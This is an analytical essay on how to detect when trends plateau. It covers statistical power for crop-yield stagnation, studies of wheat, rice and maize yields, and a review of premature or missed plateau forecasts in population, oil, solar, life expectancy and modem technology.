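Suppose that a country's wheat yield has been rising by 0.1 tonnes per hectare a year, slightly less than northwest Europe managed before the mid-1990s. The rise then stops completely. Weather pushes each harvest above or below the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, equal to five years of progress. An analyst who knows the old rate of growth fits a straight line to the n harvests since the stop, to see whether the slope is now clearly different from 0.1. The slope is

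b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the year of a harvest, yᵢ is its yield, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. With weather noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope (its typical error) is

SE = σ · √(12 / (n³ − n))

The analyst tests at the 5% level, accepting a 5% risk of announcing a change when the old trend is continuing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real stop, the change in slope must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Setting 0.1 = 2.8 × SE gives n³ − n ≈ 2,350, where n is the number of harvests. Thirteen harvests give 2,184, which is slightly too low, so the analyst needs 14.

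| Harvests since the stop | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.158 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.077 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.055 | 44% |
| 12 | 0.042 | 67% |
| 14 | 0.033 | 85% |

Detection would take 22 harvests if the weather noise were twice as large, and 9 harvests if it were half as large. Detecting a trend that had halved instead of stopping would also take 22 harvests.

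A real analyst also has to estimate the old slope. With 30 harvests from before yields stopped rising, 14 afterwards are still enough, but with only 15 from before, the analyst needs 20 afterwards. This may explain a disagreement about Dutch wheat. Grassini and colleagues found that yields had stopped rising in 1993, while another team reported that they were still going up. The other team's data began in 1979, so it had 15 years of growth to compare with the later harvests, while Grassini and colleagues had 29.

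The analyst can do better by using the level of the old trend as well as its slope. Each harvest after the stop falls further below the old line, by 0.1 tonnes in the first year, 0.2 in the second and so on. If the analyst knew that line and the year of the stop exactly, 8 harvests would be enough. For each plateau they had found in real yield data, Grassini and colleagues removed the harvests after the break and added them back one at a time until the plateau became statistically significant. This took about 8 flat years where water was reliable, as for wheat in northwest Europe, and 13 to 18 in drier regions such as the southern Great Plains of the United States. These figures may leave out slower cases, because a plateau had to be detectable by 2010 to be included.

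### How much of the world's grain had stopped improving?

Grassini and colleagues examined 36 records of rice, wheat and maize yields from 1965 to 2010. They fitted six shapes to each one:

- a straight line
- an exponential
- two straight lines with a break between them
- a rising line that becomes flat
- a flat line that begins to rise
- a curve that bends gradually into a plateau

They preferred the shape with the smallest errors, as long as its parameters were significant at the 1% level and the errors showed no drift over time. If the best two were within 5% of each other, they usually kept both. They classed a record as a slowdown rather than a plateau when the slope after the break was significant.

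Plateaus appeared in 14 of the 36 records, which covered 33% of the world's rice, 27% of its wheat and 5% of its maize, or 21% of the three crops together. A further 10% came from places where yield growth had slowed abruptly but not stopped. By 2010, growth had not returned to its earlier rate in any of the 14 records with plateaus.

Lin and Huybers (2012), in *Reckoning wheat yield trends*, compared only two shapes, a straight line and a rising line that becomes flat. The second always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter, so they had to work out how much better it should fit before they accepted that yields had levelled off. For each of 50 regions, they generated 10,000 artificial records in which yields kept rising along the straight line, with weather that was as variable as the real weather and had the same tendency for good or bad years to come in runs. They then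 counted how often a plateau improved on the straight line's fit by as much in these records as it did in the real one.

At 95% confidence, the test found that wheat yields had levelled off in 18 of 50 regions, which accounted for 28% of the world's wheat. Lin and Huybers preferred 80% confidence because they wanted to miss fewer real plateaus, and this raised the count to 27 regions with 35% of the wheat. If yields had still been rising steadily in all 50 regions, the 80% test would have found about ten plateaus by chance, and the 95% test two or three. But the 95% test could easily miss a real plateau. For average American wheat yields, it had only a 22% chance of detecting one of the kind Lin and Huybers fitted.

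Ray and colleagues (2012) reported the most alarming figures. According to the summary in *Yield growth patterns of food commodities* (Baffes and Etienne, 2024), they found that yields had never improved, had stagnated or had collapsed on 24 to 39% of the land growing maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, depending on the crop. These are shares of land, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of production in the other two studies. Grassini and colleagues also criticized the method. Many of the trends that Ray and colleagues highlighted came from places that grow very little of the crop, such as rice in Greece, and one of the curves they used to find plateaus was a cubic, which has no biological justification.

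These studies came out long after the events they described. French wheat yields stopped rising in about 1996, and the main French study appeared fourteen years later, in 2010. In 2003, Hafner found that yields were generally not stagnating in richer, higher-yielding countries. Lin and Huybers later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but they attributed the difference mainly to their statistical methods rather than their extra years of data.

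### Which of the plateaus lasted?

Wheat yields in northwest Europe have stayed on their plateau. Silva and colleagues estimate that they have averaged 7.4 tonnes per hectare across the region since the mid-1990s, with national plateaus of 7.3 in France, 7.7 in Germany, 7.9 in the United Kingdom and 8.7 in the Netherlands. French yields in 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern, at about 6.2 tonnes per hectare after a very wet season in 2024 and about 7.4 in 2025.

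Wheat yields in India rose again after two studies had found that they had levelled off. Lin and Huybers were more than 99% confident that yields had levelled off, and dated the change to 2001. Grassini and colleagues also classed Indian wheat as a plateau. But yields rose from an average of 2.7 tonnes per hectare between 2000 and 2010 to about 3.5 in 2019, an increase of about 30%. Both studies may have been right that yields were flat at the time, but a test of whether yields have stopped rising does not show how long they will stay flat.

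Chinese rice yields turned out to be still rising, but more slowly. They were about 6.3 tonnes around 2000, and *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* gives an average of 7.1 for 2020 to 2024. The increase is less than 0.04 tonnes a year, under half the pace of the 1980s and 1990s. Under Grassini and colleagues' rule, a rise that slow could easily be mistaken for a plateau until there were enough harvests to make its slope statistically significant.

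These two exceptions were also the largest plateaus on the list. India grew about 12% of the world's wheat in 2007, nearly half of the wheat that either study had placed on a plateau at its stricter level of confidence. China grows more than a quarter of the world's rice, which is most of the 33% that Grassini and colleagues reported.

Global yield growth has not slowed. Baffes and Etienne converted the output of 144 crops into calories and found a steady linear rise from 1961 to 2021, equivalent to about 33 kilograms of wheat per hectare each year. When they allowed the trend to change in 1993, around the time European wheat yields stopped rising, the estimated change was slightly upward but too small to distinguish from zero. Faster growth in some places had offset slow growth in others. Their measure also rises when farmers switch to crops with more calories per hectare, such as maize,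 so it doesn't show that each crop's yield kept rising.

A newer claim, about maize, comes from a review of treating the crop with compounds from seaweed. *Application Prospects of Alginate Oligosaccharides in Regulating Maize Stress Tolerance* describes the global yield as hovering around 5.85 tonnes per hectare since 2016. That covers only ten harvests, and the highest figure it gives is the latest, 5.97 for 2025. The area under maize has also grown by about 40% since 2005. If the new land is poorer, it will pull down the average even while yields on existing farms are rising. Grassini and colleagues found a similar flat decade in the western Corn Belt, where irrigated maize yields showed no significant rise from 2002 to 2011. The full record from 1965 showed no plateau, and they were careful not to declare one. With so few harvests, a slope can be statistically indistinguishable from both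 zero and the old trend.

### Why did European wheat stop?

Brisson, Gate and colleagues (2010), in *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, found that genetic progress in France had not slowed, so breeding did not explain the stagnation there. From 1990, a worsening climate cancelled part of that progress, through drought while the stems were growing and heat while the grain was filling. They could not rule out that changes in farming also contributed from 2000, such as fewer legumes grown in rotation with wheat and, to a lesser extent, less nitrogen fertilizer.

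French variety trials support the view that the climate has held yields back. According to *A study of genetic progress due to selection reveals a negative effect*, raw yields in these trials stagnated just as they did on farms. After correcting for differences between years, the researchers found that breeding had added between 0.065 and 0.137 tonnes a year under intensive cultivation. Since yields levelled off even in trials, farmers' decisions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

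In the Netherlands, Silva and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used a crop model to grow the same wheat variety in each year's weather from 1972 to 2016, and found that the changing climate had raised its potential yield, partly because plants grow faster with more carbon dioxide. Between 1994 and 2016, climate should have added 0.026 to 0.060 tonnes a year to yields, and breeding another 0.074 to 0.084. Farm yields rose by 0.067 to 0.114 tonnes a year less than that, which Silva and colleagues attribute to farm management. Dutch farmers earn more from root and tuber crops, so they plan their rotations around those and sow wheat late, in soil that heavy machinery has compacted.

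Both accounts could be true, since France is hotter and drier. But Silva and colleagues calculated the effect of management by subtraction, so it includes any error in the other two estimates. Their model also cannot reproduce the damage from extreme weather. Breeding gains may be overstated too, according to research described in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* (Moser, 2026). The usual method of measuring them, growing old and new varieties side by side, cannot clearly separate higher yield potential from "maintenance breeding", which preserves the yields that varieties already have. If some of the Dutch gain came from maintenance breeding, management would explain less of the shortfall.

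Lin and Huybers put more weight on policy. At about the time that yields levelled off, the European Union replaced guaranteed prices, which rewarded larger harvests, with subsidies that did not depend on harvest size. Fertilizer use fell in every western European country where yields had levelled off except Austria and Greece. But Silva and colleagues found that most of the Flevoland fields were receiving enough nitrogen to reach their full potential, so reduced fertilizer use is unlikely to be a cause there.

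Vidal (2023), in *Looking back at the causes of 25-year crop yield stagnation in Europe*, ranks climate as the first cause and considers policy an unlikely one. He estimates that European yields would be 20% higher had the old trend continued, and attributes a third of the gap to climate. The 20% looks too low. If northwest European wheat yields had kept rising by the earlier 0.12 tonnes a year, they would have been about 45% above their plateau by 2023, and the same climate loss would explain only about a seventh of that gap. Stanford University (2025) reports a study estimating that climate trends have reduced global yields of barley, maize and wheat by 4 to 13%. Losses of that size could turn slow growth into a plateau, but they could not alone have offset three decades of growth at 0.12 tonnes a year.

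### Did yield potential give an earlier warning?

Even well-run farms rarely harvest more than 80% of yield potential, according to research from 1999 that Lin and Huybers cite. Beyond that point, extra spending on the crop tends to exceed the extra income it brings in. A forecaster could therefore watch for farm yields approaching 80% instead of waiting for a run of flat harvests.

Silva and colleagues' figures allow a rough test for Dutch wheat. Official variety trials, which come close to yield potential, produced about 8 tonnes in 1972 and 12 after 2010. Farm yields rose by 0.13 tonnes a year to 8.7 in 1997 and then stopped rising. Straight lines between these points give the following values.

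| Year | Trial yield (tonnes per hectare) | Farm yield (tonnes per hectare) | Farm yield as a share of trial yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 68% |
| 1980 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 73% |
| 1990 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 79% |
| 1997 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 82% |
| 2010 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 73% |

Farms reached 80% of the yield ceiling in the early 1990s, a few years before yields stopped rising. Statistical confirmation of the plateau would have taken until at least 2005, so this warning could have come more than a decade sooner. But it would have been partly misleading, because breeders kept raising the ceiling after 1997. By 2010 farms were back at 73% of it, the same share as in 1980, when yields were rising quickly. Being close to the ceiling may help explain the start of the plateau, but it doesn't explain why yields stayed flat as the ceiling rose.

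The warning can fail, as it did in India. Wheat yields in Punjab and Haryana were near or above 80% of their potential, which Lin and Huybers offered as a possible reason for the national plateau. Yields in other parts of the country were at about 50% of their potential and had plenty of room to improve. National yields soon began to climb again, so a forecast of a lasting plateau based on the leading states would have been wrong.

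The speed at which a district closes the gap between its actual and attainable yields seems to predict stagnation better than the size of the gap. Researchers can estimate a district's attainable yield from the best 5% of yields in places with similar soil and climate. Districts that were closing the gap between 1986 and 2000 were more likely than others to stagnate between 2000 and 2012. The risk was 1.8 times as high for sugar cane and 3.75 times as high for soybeans, with most other major crops in between. This pattern was found only in hindsight, and it doesn't show exactly when yields will stop rising, but it does allow predictions. If the trends of 1998 to 2012 continued, about half of Bangladesh's rice and a third of Vietnam's would reach their attainable yield by 2030. If yields stopped rising that year, it would probably take until about 2038 to confirm it, even where irrigation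 keeps harvests reliable.

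## How often have plateaus been declared too early?

Real plateaus in crop yields can go unnoticed for a decade or more. False alarms are easier to find, because a forecast that names a ceiling or a date can be proved wrong, and in some fields people have counted them. *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014) cites a collection of 40 published forecasts of when world oil production would peak, 31 of which put the peak between 2000 and 2020. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) collected the limits that experts had set for human life expectancy. Life expectancy passed the limits proposed between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication. Each count covers a single subject, so most of the other evidence comes from individual forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

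### A ceiling of 197 million Americans

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University rediscovered Verhulst's logistic curve and fitted it to every American census from 1790 to 1910. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reproduces their reasoning. A thinly settled country encourages large families and attracts immigrants, and both effects weaken as people use up its land and other resources. The curve was

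population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313t))

where t is the number of years since 1780, so the ceiling was 197.27 million. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the forecasts and fitted a new curve to the longer record. The census counts below come from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, and all figures are in millions.

| Year | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Census count |
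|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The original curve stayed within 4% of the census for thirty years. Population growth then slowed during the Depression, and the new fit lowered the ceiling to 184 million, just before the post-war baby boom. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings.

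The 1920 curve has its inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census that Pearl and Reed used, and its ceiling is 2.1 times the population at that census. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in their simulations.

Pearl and Reed were right that growth would slow. At the 1900–1910 growth rate, the population would have reached 163 million in 1940 and 512 million in 2000, so their curve was the better forecast for both years. The censuses contained good evidence that growth was slowing but little evidence about the population at which it would stop. A logistic curve fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

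They did attach the condition that no "cataclysmic" change should intervene. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues explained that this included serious economic and social changes, any of which would call for a new curve. They could have counted the baby boom as such a change. The condition makes the theory hard to refute, but it also makes the ceiling much less useful to a planner, who needs to know about such changes in advance.

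### An oil peak that lasted 48 years

The geologist M. King Hubbert avoided the main weakness of Pearl and Reed's method by getting his ceiling from a separate source. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), a paper for the oil industry, starts from the fact that production of a finite resource must begin and end at zero. On a graph of yearly output, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced. If geologists can estimate that total, only a limited range of curves will fit.

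Hubbert estimated total American oil at 150 billion barrels, of which producers had already extracted 52.5 billion. If output peaked when half the oil was gone, they would extract another 22.5 billion barrels before the peak, or about nine years' production at the 1955 rate. His curve peaked in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed the peak only to about 1970.

American output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and by 2008 it had fallen to 1.8 billion. Then new drilling methods made it profitable to extract oil from shale, and output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 (Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023). According to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), output set another record in 2025, at 13.7 million barrels a day (about 5 billion a year), and was on course for a slightly higher one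 in 2026.

By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, well above even the higher of Hubbert's two totals. He had predicted the date of the peak correctly using a total that was too low. His estimate covered oil that producers could extract with the methods of 1956, and he expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak without causing a new one. But his own paper included a counterexample from Illinois, where output declined for about 25 years until seismic surveys revealed new fields, then reached a second, much higher peak in 1940.

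Deming argues that a single curve had little or no predictive value, since Hubbert admitted that production could have several peaks. That seems too harsh, because Hubbert's forecast would have been a good guide for half a century to anyone planning pipelines or refineries in 1956. It described the output of conventional oil fairly well, and failed when a different kind of oil changed the trend in total output.

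Hubbert's world forecast did much worse. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and expected production to peak around the year 2000. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts that peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world was already producing 23.6 billion in 1998. His Middle East figure of 375 billion barrels was itself a warning, because it was more than double the 155 billion that a leading geologist had published a few years earlier. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, Hubbert later raised the world total to about 2,000 billion barrels and forecast a peak of 40 billion barrels a year around 1995. That forecast was too early and far too high.

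Others then adopted the method. *The End of Cheap Oil* (Campbell and Laherrère, 1998) predicted that the supply of conventional oil would fall behind demand within ten years. Total oil output kept growing, although record prices by 2008 seemed to confirm the prediction. World production of all liquid fuels was higher in 2024 than in any year up to 2020, so on that measure all 31 of the forecasts for 2000 to 2020 were wrong. Those that covered only conventional oil may have been more accurate.

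### Solar panels and birth rates

A forecaster can declare a plateau too early without fitting an S-curve. In edition after edition of its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that annual solar installations would stop growing or even decline from about the date of publication. A chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra, compares these projections with what happened. Annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024.

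The IEA responds that its scenarios show the consequences of stated policies and are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any single edition, but governments kept adding support and panels kept getting cheaper, so holding policy constant led to errors in the same direction for years. Many readers probably also used the scenarios as forecasts.

The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates, where the plateau is a floor. Scott Alexander's essay shows a series of UN projections for countries with falling birth rates. In each one, the decline slows soon after the projection begins, but actual birth rates kept falling. In South Korea, the average number of children per woman fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024. If that recovery lasts, the UN will have been right that the decline would end, but wrong for years about when and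 at what level. Alexander notes that births in Colombia and Chile are still declining.

In both cases the forecasters seem to have treated recent change as unusual and expected a return to normal. That is often sensible, since an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. But it works badly on a steady trend, because every year looks exceptional compared with the years before it.

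### Limits that people outlived

Life expectancy is the average age at which newborns would die if current death rates never changed. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach without "radical innovations", and from these rates calculated a ceiling of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached a life expectancy of 65.93 years in 1921.

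S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made a similar calculation in 1990 and concluded that, without major breakthroughs in controlling ageing, people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel compared such limits with the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year. This record had risen from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85, closely following a straight line with a slope of 0.243 years per year (r² = 0.992). They argued that forecasters should extend this line, which would bring the record to 100 in about six decades.

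Oeppen and Vaupel's average of five years makes the old limits look somewhat worse than they were. It includes only limits that life expectancy had already passed, and they acknowledged that some newer limits had not yet been passed. It also compares each limit with the highest life expectancy of any country. Dublin based his limit of 64.75 years on American death rates, and American life expectancy did not reach it until the early 1940s. The New Zealand figure came from a small immigrant population that may have been unusually healthy. Even so, Dublin's limit lasted less than fifteen years in the United States.

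Oeppen and Vaupel also argued that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, the record would already be rising more slowly. That would be true on a logistic curve, but not necessarily when damping starts late, as in Sandberg and colleagues' example. The record's linear rise up to 2000 was therefore weak evidence about the following decades.

### The slowdown came late

Japanese women still have the highest life expectancy in the world in Japan's official ranking, at 87.33 years in 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. Oeppen and Vaupel's line would have put the record above 90 by then. Since they wrote, the record has risen by about 0.1 years per year, less than half the old pace.

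The slowdown is widespread. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found that gains slowed after 2011 in every country it studied except Norway, and *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* dates the slowdown in many rich countries to around 2012, well before COVID-19. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) found that average gains across 450 regions of Western Europe fell from 72 days a year in the 1990s to 40 in the 2010s for women, and from 101 to 65 for men.

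Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Extending that trend would give people born in 1980 a life expectancy of 100. Andrade and colleagues instead forecast death rates at each age, using six methods. The forecast gains for people born between 1939 and 2000 were 37 to 52% smaller, and life expectancy stayed below 100 for every birth year.

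Forecasts of slowing deserve suspicion in this field. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods underestimated life expectancy, by as much as 2.4 years on average, while the most accurate was off by 0.4 years. The errors were smaller than the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, so they probably don't explain all of the forecast slowdown.

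More of the slowdown comes from deaths already avoided than from guesses about old age. In Switzerland, falling death rates among children under five added 0.24 years to life expectancy per birth year from 1900 to 1938, but only 0.07 per birth year after that. So few young children now die that saving all of them would add little to life expectancy. The straight line had continued through the late twentieth century because falling death rates among older people replaced those among the young as the source of gains, much as one technology replaces another.

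Olshansky considers himself vindicated. In 2024 he said the answer was "exactly as we had predicted", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Human Lifespan Might Be About to Hit a Ceiling, Experts Say*. He told TIME (2024) that his group had predicted in 1990 that gains would begin to slow early in the twenty-first century. If so, the timing was good, but the group's numerical limit had proved wrong within six years.

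His new evidence also needs careful reading. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* emphasizes that the longest-lived populations have gained only six and a half years of life expectancy since 1990. His data end in 2019, so the gain averages 0.22 years per year over 29 years, close to Oeppen and Vaupel's trend. The slowdown becomes clear only when researchers compare the earlier and later parts of the period.

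Slower progress also doesn't show that people are reaching a biological limit. The European study found that deaths from heart disease and cancer were falling more slowly and that obesity was rising. Bonnet and colleagues connect the slowdown with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, too young for a limit on the human lifespan to be an obvious explanation. In the region with the highest female life expectancy, that figure rose by 56 days a year in the 1990s and 48 in the 2010s. Those gains are fairly steady, though only about half the 89 days a year by which the world record used to rise. Better prevention could speed up progress again in the regions that have fallen behind.

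By 2002, predictions that life expectancy was about to level off had been wrong for more than seventy years, so it was reasonable to distrust new ones. Yet gains slowed within about a decade. The earlier failures discredited the methods for calculating a ceiling, but they could not show that the trend would continue.

### Can anyone state a rate?

The table lists the main dated forecasts from these cases and from the earlier histories of chips and aircraft. A forecast of continued growth counts as a missed plateau if growth stopped or slowed sharply.

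| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Pearl and Reed | US population stays below 197 million | Passed in the 1960s | False alarm |
| 1928 | Dublin | Life expectancy stays below 64.75 | Already passed in New Zealand | False alarm |
| 1956 | Hubbert | US oil output peaks in 1965–1970 | Peaked in 1970; new record in 2018 | Correct for 48 years |
| 1956 | Hubbert | World oil output peaks about 2000 | Higher in 2024 | False alarm |
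| 1960 | Aerospace Industries Association | Aircraft speed levels off near Mach 4 within ten years | Record unbroken since 1976 | Correct |
| 1967 | FAA | Market for 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990 | None entered service | Missed plateau |
| 1975 | Moore | Chip components double every two years, not every year | Growth slowed at once | Correct |
| About 1978 | Lithography experts | Light cannot print features below 1,440 nm | 45 nm by 2010 | False alarm |
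| 1990 | Olshansky and colleagues | No more than 35 further years at age 50 | Passed in 1996 | False alarm |
| 1998 | Campbell and Laherrère | World oil output peaks soon after 2000 | Higher in 2024 | False alarm |
| 2002 | Gelsinger | Chips run at 30 GHz by 2010 | Stuck near 4 GHz | Missed plateau |
| 2002 | Oeppen and Vaupel | Record life expectancy keeps rising by 0.25 years a year | Less than half that pace | Missed plateau |
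| 2000s and 2010s | IEA | Yearly solar installations level off | Rose to about 600 GW | False alarm |
| Repeated | UN | Falling birth rates soon flatten | Many kept falling | False alarm |

Eight of the eleven plateau forecasts (about 70%) were false alarms, but the rate among all such forecasts may differ, because these eleven are ones people still discuss, and people discuss spectacular failures most. Alexander collected his examples for what he calls a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", which by design excludes forecasts that came true.

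Correct forecasts also tend to look obvious afterwards. People usually remember Moore's 1975 forecast for the two-year doubling time and forget that he was predicting a slowdown. Once aircraft had stopped getting faster, it was easy to say that any good engineer could have seen it coming.

Forecasts about technologies that were later abandoned are even less likely to be remembered. If an engineer in 1980 said that a component had little room left to improve, and the industry dropped it, few people would have had reason to quote the remark later. The forecast might also have caused the outcome, as Christensen suggested for disk drives. Either way, a history written from famous quotations will leave out many engineers who were right about forgotten technologies, while including those who were wrong about light.

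Missed plateaus are probably undercounted as well. The table has only three, partly because few people announce that a trend will continue. People usually just assume it in a sales plan or a budget, and nobody records that assumption as a forecast unless the result is as expensive as Concorde.

It is even unclear what should count as one case. The IEA's solar projections take up one row here, but could take up a row for every edition. A forecaster who keeps predicting the same plateau can produce any number of false alarms. In the collection of 40 oil forecasts, at least 31 failed on the broad measure of output, but many of the forecasters used similar methods and data, so their errors were not all independent.

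Researchers would need every forecast made about an unbiased sample of technologies to calculate how often plateaus are declared too early in general. To find plateaus that forecasters missed, they could start with the 18 that AI Impacts identified and search for what experts said in the years before each one began.

Such a rate would still depend heavily on how common plateaus are. Suppose that 10 of 100 technologies will level off within five years. A forecaster predicts a plateau for 7 of them, but also for 18 of the other 90, so only 7 of the 25 predictions, or 28%, are correct. But if periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, as in AI Impacts' series, and were equally likely to end in any year, about 22 of 100 would end within five years. With the same skill, about half of the forecaster's predictions would then be correct. Even in the first case the predictions are useful, because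 a technology on the forecaster's list is nearly three times as likely to level off as one picked at random.

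## What signs came before real plateaus?

Nobody has an unbiased count of past forecasts, so another way to judge new ones is to look at what engineers could see before earlier technologies levelled off. Five signs come up repeatedly: a physical limit is close, research effort is rising faster than results, the next improvement would cost more than buyers will pay, the successor technology is not ready, and designers have turned to other goals.

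A sign gives no warning of a plateau if it is just as common where progress continues, so studying only plateaus would make these signs look more useful than they are. For each sign, the table therefore includes technologies that kept improving as well as those that stopped.

| Sign | Preceded a plateau in | Also appeared in, while progress continued |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit close at hand | Processor clock speed, hard-disk density | Telephone modems, optical lithography |
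| Effort rising faster than results | Processor clock speed | Transistors per chip, American corn yields |
| Next step too expensive | Power-station efficiency, airliner speed | Chipmaking machines (buyers paid far more than expected) |
| No successor ready | Processor clock speed, hard-disk density | Optical lithography |
| Designers turning to other goals | Power-station efficiency, hard-disk density | Flash memory |

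These cases are well documented but aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from them how often each sign correctly predicts a plateau. But every sign appeared at least once in a technology that kept improving.

### A physical limit close at hand

A telephone modem turns data into sounds that can travel over a voice line. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a channel with limited bandwidth and some noise has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably:

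C = W · log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. On a line with a bandwidth of 2,400 hertz and a signal 631 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 22,000 bits per second. With 3,429 hertz and a ratio of 1,585, it is about 36,000.

Experts repeatedly underestimated the limit, even with an exact formula. Prandoni (2004), in *Information Theory in Modem Practice*, recalls that some had considered 4,800 bits per second unbeatable. A paper from the early 1990s criticized them for being hasty, then tentatively put the limit at 19,200. Later modems reached 33,600. Better coding brought modems closer to Shannon's limit, but the limit also rose as telephone companies improved their networks. Between the two lines described above, the wider bandwidth raises the limit by 43% and the lower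 noise by another 14%.

At 33,600 bits per second, modems were within about 7% of the limit for a good line. This time the limit held for the channel engineers had assumed, so they changed the channel, as *An Equalizer Design Technique for the PCM Modem* (Ayanoglu, Dagdeviren and colleagues, 1998) explains. Telephone exchanges measured the voltage on each line 8,000 times a second and rounded it to one of about 256 levels. On a digital network, this rounding was the main source of noise. But internet providers increasingly had digital connections to the network, so they could send the levels themselves and avoid the rounding. The limit from provider to customer became 8,000 × 8 bits, or 64,000 bits per second.

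Modems sold as "56K" soon used this method. Saltzer (1997), in *Can X2 modems possibly work?*, made it a classroom puzzle, because students who knew Shannon's formula would think such a modem impossible. Dial-up modems never exceeded 56,000 bits per second, but broadband then used the same copper wires without the voice network's filters. Prandoni notes that the wires can carry tens of megabits per second, hundreds of times the limit modem designers had calculated.

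Engineers got past the limits of optical lithography in a similar way, but could not get past the heat limit on clock speed. A calculated limit is therefore a better warning when engineers can't change the conditions it assumes. In 1990 a modem designer could not change the telephone network, but telephone companies were already changing it for their own reasons.

### Research effort rising faster than results

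If easy improvements come first, later ones should need more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this effect by treating growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay does not count as more effort. For computer chips, it counts spending by chip companies and their equipment suppliers. Doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since density grew at a roughly constant rate, research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

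They found the same pattern in farming. Research on improving corn and soybean seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while American corn yields kept rising in a straight line. The increase in research is smaller if work on crop protection, such as pesticides, is also counted.

Anyone who took this sign as a warning of a plateau would have been wrong about chip density for more than forty years. In that time density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, which is only 14% more researchers for each doubling, or about 7% a year. An industry with fast-growing sales can afford that for decades. Clock speed stalled in 2004, in the same industry and with much of the same research budget, so total effort did not show which trend was about to stop and which would continue.

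The more useful question is whether research effort can keep growing. If the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, the same relationship implies that progress would have slowed gradually, with no definite ceiling. Density would still have doubled in about two years at first, but after about 15 years a doubling would have taken four.

One objection to the paper is that exponential growth is an arbitrary standard. *Must-Read*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, points out that going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density is a much bigger step than doubling the 1970 density. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. This objection works for chips but not for corn, because corn yields rose by a steady number of bushels each year while seed research grew more than twentyfold. Each researcher therefore achieved less in bushels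 as well as in percentages.

Another reply concerns how people use the result, which is evidence that progress is taking more research effort, not that it is slowing. A review on the research blog Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues accept that some measures are advancing as usual and ask how much effort the progress takes. Their measure of effort is also broad, because chip companies' research budgets pay for new designs and lower power use as well as greater density.

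The sign can also be absent before a plateau. American electric utilities spent only 0.23% of their revenue on research in 1970, well after the efficiency of their power stations had stopped improving. Equipment manufacturers did most of the research, but the utilities' own spending did not indicate a struggle against a limit.

### Steam power and the cost of the next step

A steam power station burns fuel to make steam, which drives a turbine that generates electricity. Its thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. The historian Richard Hirsh described how this efficiency stalled in a 1989 book about American utilities. Drawing on that book, Gordon (2003) reports in *Forward into the Past* that average efficiency rose from 3% in 1880 to 22% in 1947, reached about 33% in the late 1950s, and then stopped improving.

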